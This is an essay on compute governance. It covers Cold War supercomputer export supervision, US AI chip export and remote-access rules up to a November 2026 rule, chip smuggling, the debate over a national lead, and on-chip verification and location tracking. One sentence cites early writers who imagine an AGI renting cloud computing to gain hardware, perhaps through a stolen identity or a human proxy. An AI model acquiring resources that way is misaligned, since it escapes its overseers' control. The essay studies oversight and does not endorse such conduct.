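Offers of supervision did not always persuade the US government to allow a sale. Under President Carter, it refused to let the Control Data Corporation sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76 computer, whose stated purpose was weather forecasting. Time reported that the company had offered to have its own technicians run the machine and to program it to raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task.

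### India's Cray

When India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, American officials feared that it would help India design nuclear weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. To supervise the machine's use, the United States demanded that Americans operate it and make surprise inspections. India called these demands an infringement of its sovereignty, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the United States was reportedly no longer insisting on them.

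India had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14. The US and Indian governments signed agreements for the $20 million sale in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. NCMRWF, the Indian weather centre that received the machine, says the computer was dedicated on 25 March 1989.

The conditions were still strict. ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby* describes high fences, armed guards and a computer room that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter. The meteorologist Jagdish Shukla, who set up the forecasting system, was the only person of Indian origin with access. Geospatial World adds that a gatekeeper appointed by the United States monitored who entered and what the computer was processing. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports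 that direct American security lasted until 1994.

There is some evidence that the safeguards worked. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) recounts an Indian newspaper report that engineers had been unable to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray officials cited the report as proof. But the safeguards also kept away India's space agency, which wanted to process radar images of the ground and had to look for another computer.

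A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years about how to supervise it, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. By then Indian engineers had built their own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. It was probably less useful than that figure suggests, since many programs run poorly on a machine made of so many parts. Still, the Param cost about $350,000 and required no American supervision, and it had found 14 buyers, including two Russian research institutes.

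Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought this showed the policy was right, because a country's ability to make a weak weapon is no reason to sell it a strong one. His argument holds as long as the foreign machine stays much weaker. The delay also gave India a reason to become a supplier, and it could sell to countries that the United States would have refused.

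### Using a machine from somewhere else

Controls on supercomputer sales achieved little if people from communist countries could use the machines in the West. In 1984 the United States and Japan therefore agreed to include a "no access" clause barring these users in their foreign sales. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) records how American officials then struggled to apply an equivalent rule at home.

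Not counting the Defense Department's, the world had 109 American-made supercomputers, 65 of them in the United States. Scientists from communist countries had used American ones for hundreds of hours. Officials considered three options: refusing these scientists visas or restricting what they could do on a visit, allowing exceptions to a general ban, or letting the computer centres run approved programs for the scientists. They feared that the third option would burden the centres and undermine the agreement with Japan.

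Remote use was harder to control, even though only a few dozen machines were involved and most people did not yet have internet access. Anyone could hire time on two private supercomputers, and the owners of such machines knew less about their customers than a university knew about its users. The National Science Foundation, which was funding new supercomputer centres, said there were too many remote terminals for the proposed security measures to be workable.

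Later licences dealt with remote use directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* reports that in 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on constant monitoring, inspection of programs and limits on who could use exported supercomputers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles export licences, and the standard conditions in its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* forbade remote "computational access", the ability to create, load or run a program, without permission. Sending a transaction to an approved program, as a bank's customers do, did not count. The distinction would be useful for AI, because someone who asks a chatbot a question has far less control over the hardware than someone who rents a cluster to train a model.

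People disagreed about how remote access affected supervision. When Israel wanted a Cray supercomputer that several institutions would share over a network, Cray argued that weapons designers would avoid an open network because they needed secrecy. An American official quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray was assuming that someone would notice suspicious work, which becomes less likely as the number of users grows.

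### What the early AI writers said about renting

The early writers on AI risk made almost no use of this history. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention in passing that an AGI could rent cloud computing to get more hardware, but they had in mind the AI itself as the customer, rather than its developers. Requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities might hinder such an AI, unless it had stolen an identity or found a person willing to rent on its behalf.

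In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, published a research agenda for AI governance that covered technical inputs to AI, such as computing power. It listed questions for researchers and did not propose a licensing scheme. Hwang discussed licences for exporting chips the same year. None of the early proposals required permission to rent a computing cluster.

Berglas and Branwen had little reason to distinguish between renting computers and buying them. Amazon had only begun renting out computers in 2006, and the AI they feared would need a clever program more than a huge training run. If one computer was enough, it hardly mattered whether its user owned it. Ownership began to matter when training a leading model took thousands of chips, because a developer could rent them for a few months instead of buying them.

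### Export licences since 2022

Under the rules of October 2022, companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and officials normally refused it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary also came to need a licence, wherever the subsidiary was, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance in May 2026. But the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a data centre owned by someone else.

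In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The rule would mainly have created a register, although it would also have let the department restrict particular customers. The department had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later.

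Another approach was to license data centres in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let approved data centres in certain countries receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. This resembles the old supervised sales, because permission depends on how much the government trusts the site and its operator.

The most ambitious scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes as a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while countries such as China and Russia remained cut off. Most other countries each had a quota of 790 million TPP, the export rules' measure of chip performance, until the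 end of 2027, though trusted companies could get more. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country's quota was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, unless their developers had published them. Without this requirement, a company could have trained a model at home and sent the weights abroad.

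The rule came closer than any other measure to a worldwide licence for computing power, but no government ever enforced it. American companies and several US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It formally did so eighteen months later.

Policy towards China also changed several times. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made for Chinese customers. In July it told NVIDIA that it would grant licences for the chip, and in August NVIDIA agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

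The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026. Officials would now judge applications case by case, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). An independent laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. For each type of chip, NVIDIA may ship China at most half as many as it ships to customers in the United States.

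Members of Congress wanted firmer rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to the remote use of controlled chips. In the same month, a House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales.

### The rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted renting computing power without waiting for a new law. Its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on 19 November.

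Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will give certain customers a "significant volume" of computing power. These customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it. If the data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to apply for a licence. Officials decide case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts, like those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

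A volume counts as significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one. The threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at half their top speed, these chips would take about 50 days to do the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the lower efficiency of DeepSeek's own training run, they would take about five months. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough chips for the largest training runs, but a Chinese developer could still train a good model without anyone needing a licence. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres, although splitting one training run among them would be slow and difficult.

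The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are made. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and may penalise governments that tolerate evasion.

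The table applies these provisions to some invented cases.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports H100s for local customers | Yes |
| An American company sends H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia for American customers | No, but the shipment must be reported |
| The American company plans to rent 2,000 of those H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| A German company imports H100s and rents 500 to a Chinese AI developer, its only Chinese customer | No |
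| The German company rents 2,000 to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No |

Data centres that already had large Chinese customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is indirect because the rule controls shipments and transfers of chips abroad, not renting. For the same reason, the rule does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would address remote use directly.

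Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say that some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be disputed. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

### Smuggling and the Chinese lag

A licence requirement also encourages smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in the previous year. Their central estimate was 140,000, about seventy times as many as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. A typical method is to sell the chips to a company in a third country, which then sends them to China.

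The choice of the five countries in the November rule reflects this concern. Prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men in 2025 with lying about the final destination of servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of another investigation connected with Singapore, to see whether American officials mishandled it.

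It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is useful evidence because he had little reason to flatter American policy. But DeepSeek trained its best-known model on H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed NVIDIA to sell to China until late 2023. The model's success is therefore weak evidence about how well the later, stricter rules worked.

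Scher and colleagues put the leading Chinese company about six months behind the leading American ones. Ho and colleagues' equation can be used to estimate roughly how large a shortage of compute could explain that gap. A developer with the same methods as its rivals but a tenth of their compute would have a capability score about 0.39 lower (0.168 × ln 10). Leading models gain about 0.55 a year, so that developer would be eight or nine months behind. A six-month gap corresponds to having a fifth of the rivals' compute.

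A shortage of chips could therefore account for the whole gap, though other things, such as worse methods, probably contribute. By the same calculation, the gap would remain under a year even if licences permanently kept Chinese developers at a tenth of the American level. The shortage may matter more once a model is finished, because a company with fewer chips can serve fewer customers and run fewer copies.

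### Delay for everyone or a lead for one country

Joy, Berglas and Branwen considered restrictions that would slow their own countries as well as others. The American licences don't slow the United States, where a company can buy as many AI chips as it can afford without needing permission. As long as chips are scarce, those that China cannot buy go to other buyers, and the world's total stays about the same.

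The H200 rule shows particularly clearly that the purpose is not to slow AI, because it sets no fixed limit on the number of chips. Its quota is a ratio, so the more chips NVIDIA sells in the United States, the more it may sell to China. If it shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send China 500,000, with over a third of the computing capacity planned for Colossus 2.

The November rule is meant to protect American security and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order replaced the older term, but it means today's AI, not the superhuman kind Bostrom wrote about. The bureau is concerned with what other countries might do with AI, whereas Berglas feared the AI itself, whoever built it.

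### Does a lead buy safety?

Some people who share the early writers' fears still support the licences. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the main reason in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to begin improving AI very quickly, and thought developers would then need time to keep them under control. In his view, a two-year lead over rivals would let developers slow down and still finish first, but a two-month lead would not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that export controls could give the United States and its allies a lasting lead if they kept China from getting millions of chips.

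This justifies the licences only if close competition makes developers careless, the licences lengthen the lead, the leader uses some of that lead for safety, and the leader can be trusted with so much power.

The claim about competition has some theoretical support. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. If skill matters much more than this extra speed, the best team is well ahead and has little reason to take risks, but if the teams are close, they all take fewer precautions. Adding more teams also makes the race more dangerous.

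But in that model the competitors are teams, and licences hold back only the foreign ones. An American company that is six months ahead of China cannot safely pause for six months if another American company is a few weeks behind. It first needs an agreement with its domestic rivals, such as Pachocki's "common limits". Licences could make such an agreement easier to accept by holding back foreign developers who might otherwise overtake everyone who signed, but they do not bring the agreement about.

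The controls might also make the race worse. A country that cannot buy the best chips has good reason to think its rival wants to dominate it, and may put more money into AI and take more risks. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered an arms race over AGI one of the worst possible outcomes. Supporters of the controls reply that China was already trying to lead in AI and would not have slowed down if Americans had sold it more chips. That is plausible, but it does not address how much China is willing to risk to get that lead.

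The lead may also be temporary. India built the Param after Washington delayed the sale of a Cray supercomputer, and China's Sunway TaihuLight became the world's fastest computer after the United States cut off the supply of Intel chips. Huawei is now developing its own AI processors. If refusing to sell chips helps a rival industry grow, the United States gains some years of advantage but loses a means of pressure that it would need for any worldwide limit. Defenders of the controls can answer that China would have built this industry anyway, and that Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement on AI safety. So far it has instead asked for a share of the revenue from the H200 and set conditions in the Federal Register on quantities, customers and the testing of chips.

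A lead in AI long enough to allow careful work might also let a country dominate all the others, and export licences do not restrain the country that issues them. Amodei and Aschenbrenner would rather see democracies in that position than China's government. Many people would agree, but voters may have little influence over a secret project run by a few officials and companies. Bostrom had seen an advantage in one project getting far ahead, since it could stop the others from competing, but that project would have to use its power well.

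In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a large lead would give a state less time to work on safety than Aschenbrenner hoped, because rivals would act before it achieved dominance.

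### Keeping chips from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless support strict licensing, to keep advanced chips from terrorists and other "rogue actors" who might use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids. Rival governments could share that aim. The three compare AI chips to the material for nuclear bombs, and want governments to know where the advanced ones are. Sellers would need licences, and would have to keep records of their customers and report resales.

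This system is closer to the early proposals than the present export rules are. China has as much reason as the United States to fear a new disease, so it could run a similar system without accepting a weaker position. The comparison with nuclear material is less convincing, because a terrorist group could copy a published model instead of training its own. The group could rent the few dozen chips needed to run it, far fewer than the 760 or so at which the November rule applies.

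Licensing chips could keep terrorists from training a powerful model of their own, but they were already unlikely to do so. To stop them from running someone else's model, governments would have to license even very small amounts of computing power or keep the most dangerous models from being published. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends protecting model weights as well as chips.

### The chipmakers' case

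Chipmakers argue that the licences weaken the lead they are supposed to protect. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, called the export controls a failure. He said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, while Chinese competitors had gained customers and government support. NVIDIA uses its profits to develop better chips, so losing sales also reduces its research. And if AI developers everywhere write their programs for American chips, they will find it hard to switch to Huawei's.

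NVIDIA would profit if governments accepted this argument, but Khan and Flynn, who had no commercial interest in it, made part of it in 2020 when they recommended keeping China dependent on imported chips. The Param also illustrates what chipmakers fear, since a customer frustrated by American licences became a competitor.

The argument for granting licences is strongest where a Chinese company would otherwise buy a Chinese chip. As long as Chinese factories can make only a limited number of good AI chips, Huawei can sell its own chips anyway, so an imported H200 mostly adds to China's supply. Over several years, however, Huawei's sales give it and its suppliers the money to build more factories. A government that expects the decisive advances in AI within two or three years therefore has good reason to refuse the licences, but one that expects them in fifteen has to give much more weight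 to the Chinese industry that its refusals help to create.

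## Chips that report on or limit their own use

A licence can set conditions on where chips go and who uses them, but officials have few ways to check whether the buyer is meeting those conditions once the chips are delivered. The American task force on the Intourist sale wanted IBM staff to do this in person. An on-chip mechanism, a function that reports on or limits how people use a chip, could do part of that work automatically. Engineers can build it into the chip itself, its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls it) or its drivers (the programs through which the rest of the computer uses it).

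Location mechanisms prove where a chip is, recording mechanisms keep evidence of what it has computed, and limiting mechanisms can slow it down or stop it from running. A government that only wants to stop smuggling needs to know where each chip is, but one that wants to enforce a limit on training has to know what the chips are computing or be able to stop them.

### Hardware as proof

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage and his co-authors, was the only early text to call for anything of this kind. They wanted AI developers to be able to make claims that outsiders could check. A company might say that it kept its users' data private or had trained a model with a certain amount of compute, but the public could only take its word for it.

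"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 report, recommended that companies and universities develop security features for AI chips. Many ordinary processors already had secure enclaves, areas where a program can run without the computer's owner being able to read or alter it. The processor can also confirm to an outsider which program is running there. A hospital could, for instance, send patient records to an enclave on a company's computer and know that the company could use them only for the agreed calculation. GPUs lacked secure enclaves in 2020, but NVIDIA added a version to the H100 two years later.

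Brundage and his co-authors also wanted at least one AI laboratory to measure the compute used in a single project very precisely and report whether others could do the same. When Amodei and Hernandez estimated training compute in 2018, they often had to guess what fraction of the chips' top speed the developers had achieved.

None of this would have restricted anyone. The third hardware recommendation was that governments fund more computing power for academics, so that they could test companies' claims. Brundage and his co-authors wanted more people to have computing power, unlike Berglas, who had wanted there to be less of it. But a chip that lets a customer verify which program it is running can also let a government do so.

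### Catching a forbidden training run

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* set out how inspectors could use such evidence to enforce rules on training. The rules might limit training compute, forbid certain data or require approval for models that do too well on a dangerous task. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind had trained with about 5.8 × 10²³ operations.

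At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could put harmless weights into the memory just beforehand. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds only some of the weights. The copy goes into the developer's own storage, and the chip calculates a hash from it, which is a short code. Changing a single weight would change the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from it. The chip keeps the hash where only the firmware can write.

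The developer keeps a record of the training run, which Shavit calls a transcript. It contains the training data in the order they were used, the settings, the random numbers used at the start, and complete copies of the model saved during training. At first the inspectors get only hashes of these files, which let them detect later changes without seeing the contents.

The inspectors then pick some chips at random, read the hashes stored on them and ask for the matching transcripts. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so they repeat only short stretches. They take one saved copy of the model, continue the training with the declared data, and compare their result with the next saved copy. If W is the developer's copy and W′ is the inspectors' result, the test is

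‖W − W′‖ < ε

where the left side is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a small tolerance. An exact match is too much to ask, because tiny variations in the hardware make even identical runs drift apart. The work takes place on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, so the inspectors never see the data or the weights. If the transcript passes, they can use the same cluster to check whether the training run obeyed the rules.

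### Why a few chips can be enough

Training a large model takes many chips, and evidence from any one of them can expose the run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and uses 4,030 of them for a year on the part of a training run that goes beyond the legal limit. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip picked at random has a 4 per cent chance of being one of the 4,030 and, if it is, a 95 per cent chance of having copied its weights at least once in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8 per cent chance of finding evidence, and 59 inspections in a year have about a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.962⁵⁹) of finding it at least once.

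Using more chips for a shorter time would make the run easier to find, and using fewer chips for longer would hardly help, because the inspectors would return more times before the run ended.

By Shavit's figures, the number of inspections needed for a 90 per cent chance of detection within a month of a run's end rises quickly as runs get smaller.

| Operations beyond the limit | H100s needed for a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
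|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. For runs of 10²⁵ operations and 10 million chips three times as fast as those in the table, the system would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. For 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the same calculation gives about 2,300. If the limit had to fall sixfold every year to keep up with better methods, the number needed for 10²⁵ operations would rise from 232 to about 1,400 after one year and 8,400 after two, even if nobody made any more chips.

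A copy of the weights is evidence of a violation only if the chip saved it after the run passed the limit. The guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors could compensate by looking for runs that reach half the limit, and with an even lower threshold they could also catch a run before it finished.

### What the sampling argument takes for granted

The statistics are sound, but sampling is useful only if inspectors have a complete list of chips and can trust what they find on each one. Shavit would build the list by tracking every advanced chip from factory to owner. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features. Several companies could also lend a few chips each to the same forbidden training run, so inspectors might have to treat all the chips in a country, or in the world, as a single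 pool.

Security engineers generally accept that a chip's owner, who has unlimited time alone with it, can defeat its defences. Most such attacks leave physical traces, so Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage. The scheme therefore needs people to handle the chips and cannot simply collect reports over the internet.

The transcripts are harder to check, because a developer might invent a harmless training run that seems to lead to the same weights. Researchers had proposed tests for a related problem, how someone can prove that they trained a given model, but others had found ways to fool those tests. Shavit's inspectors would face a tougher opponent, who knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. He left the design of a reliable test to future research. In the meantime, inspectors could keep some of their tests secret,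 as nuclear inspectors do, so that a cheat could not be sure a forgery would pass.

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot easily distinguish it from training. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt. The inspectors could then rule out forbidden training only on the chips they were allowed to monitor.

### Designs since 2024

Later designs add ways to stop a chip from doing what the rules forbid. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes two. In one, a chip needs a digital licence for a set amount of computing, and it stops when the licence runs out unless the owner gets a new one. In the other, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed group of other chips, so nobody can assemble thousands of them into a cluster for training.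 RAND suggested that the United States could exempt chips with such limits from export controls, which would let companies sell more chips abroad.

James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2025. Their design puts a second processor next to the AI chip to check its work against a set of rules, and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering. Governments could agree on new rules later without replacing the hardware, which would suit a threshold that has to keep changing. They could also examine the design of the checking processor, so no country would have to trust another country's manufacturer.

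*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) collects ideas from a workshop of specialists from several fields. It suggests that chips could report how much compute was used for training and a cluster's layout and location, but it mostly lists questions that engineers have yet to answer.

Chips that limit their own use have some precedent. Shavit mentions that NVIDIA had used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. NVIDIA introduced the limit in 2021 to leave more cards for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on the first of these cards, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it completely. NVIDIA could protect an expensive data-centre chip much better than a gaming card. But a chip that trains leading AI models is also worth much more effort to unlock,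 and some of the people trying would work for governments.

Of all these ideas, only location checking seems to have gone from designs and experiments into regular use.

### How a delay shows where a chip is

A ping-based check tests whether a chip is near a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signature shows that the right chip answered, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is close by.

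Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In optical fibre, signals travel at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum to 1,000 kilometres. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, since part of the route might be a radio link. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, even the 1,500-kilometre limit rules out mainland China and the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 1,900 kilometres away.

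The method can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, because the chip's owner can delay the reply on purpose but cannot make the signal travel faster. If the round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, which would include Beijing, or it could be in the next street on a congested network.

Regulators would need servers close to the data centres they want to check, especially near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer within about one millisecond to show that it was not in China.

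CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compared this method with alternatives such as inventory software, video inspections and asking owners to post chips to an inspector. It found that pings, backed up by physical inspections, were the most robust and practical choice, with a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. Inspections alone would become too expensive as the number of chips grew. CSET recommends letting companies try several methods before the government prescribes one, and keeping a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

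But CSET thinks people have paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses, and expects the method to produce leads for investigators rather than proof. A chip that does not respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in its box. If 2 per cent of a million exported chips failed to respond for innocent reasons, investigators would have 20,000 false leads. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also have another machine respond in its place.

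Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia, the chips will still pass every check because they are where they are supposed to be.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its first version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would also require licence holders to tell the government if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department would have a year to study whether chips should have further security mechanisms, which might later include functions that record or limit computing.

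The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also changed the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a security mechanism to "secured by" one, which leaves room for methods outside the chip. The late August text (US House of Representatives, 2025) kept the one-year deadline and also covered chips that change hands within a foreign country.

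The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to comply: inspections of data centres, statements by the companies themselves, or pings when a chip comes online. The bill's effect would depend heavily on which method the Commerce Department accepted, because a company's statement that its chips are in Malaysia adds little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

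Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence act that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the bill would be part of a package of Senate amendments, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December.

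AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the defence bill of 8 December includes the measure. Like the Match Act, it was not yet law, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would also ban exports to China of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for 18 months. The ban would make smuggling these chips more profitable and tracking them more useful.

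### What chipmakers can do and what they say

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, gave a different account in November. He had discussed the technical details with NVIDIA's representatives, and said they never put anything in writing but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this.

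Foster's account relies on his memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. But other evidence supports his account. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts had told Reuters the technology for tracking chips was available, and that Foster said much of it was already in NVIDIA's products. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips. It can show which country a chip is in, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*. A year later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had "developed and deployed" this software to help detect and prevent smuggling. At the same hearing he admitted that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen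 Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

It is hard to call location tracking infeasible after that, but nobody has shown that it works against an owner who wants to falsify a chip's location. Software that helps honest customers look after their chips is useful against smuggling only if customers have to run it and cannot easily falsify the result. NVIDIA has begun to address the first condition. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that the company will make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers.

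### Security and trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that every function added to a chip gives attackers something new to exploit, and that allied countries would run the same weakened chips. A well-known precedent is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration promoted from 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let the government recover the keys. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption and disable the government's access, and hardly anyone bought the chip.

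This objection is more serious the more the function can do. An attacker who took over a function that only answers pings would learn roughly where some chips are, but one who took over a function that can switch chips off could stop a country's data centres. Shavit points out that many of the features his scheme needs, such as firmware that only the manufacturer can change, are good security practice anyway and protect developers against theft of their models. The security case against simple location checks is therefore fairly weak, but it is strong against chips that can refuse to run.

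In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain supposed security risks in the H20, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors and should never have any. Such suspicion gives foreign buyers a reason to prefer Huawei, which is what American chipmakers fear most.

Supporters of the act reply that buyers have no equally good alternative. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Supporters also argue that tracking would make it easier to sell chips abroad, because Americans could sell to Malaysia or Indonesia without worrying that the chips would end up in China. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location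 tracking gains industry support*, an article from June 2026, describes a letter in which several companies backed the act. The argument about foreign sales has become stronger since the rule of November 2026, which requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to either country. A buyer in Malaysia might well rather buy a chip that reports its location than wait a long time for a licence.

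### A licence to run

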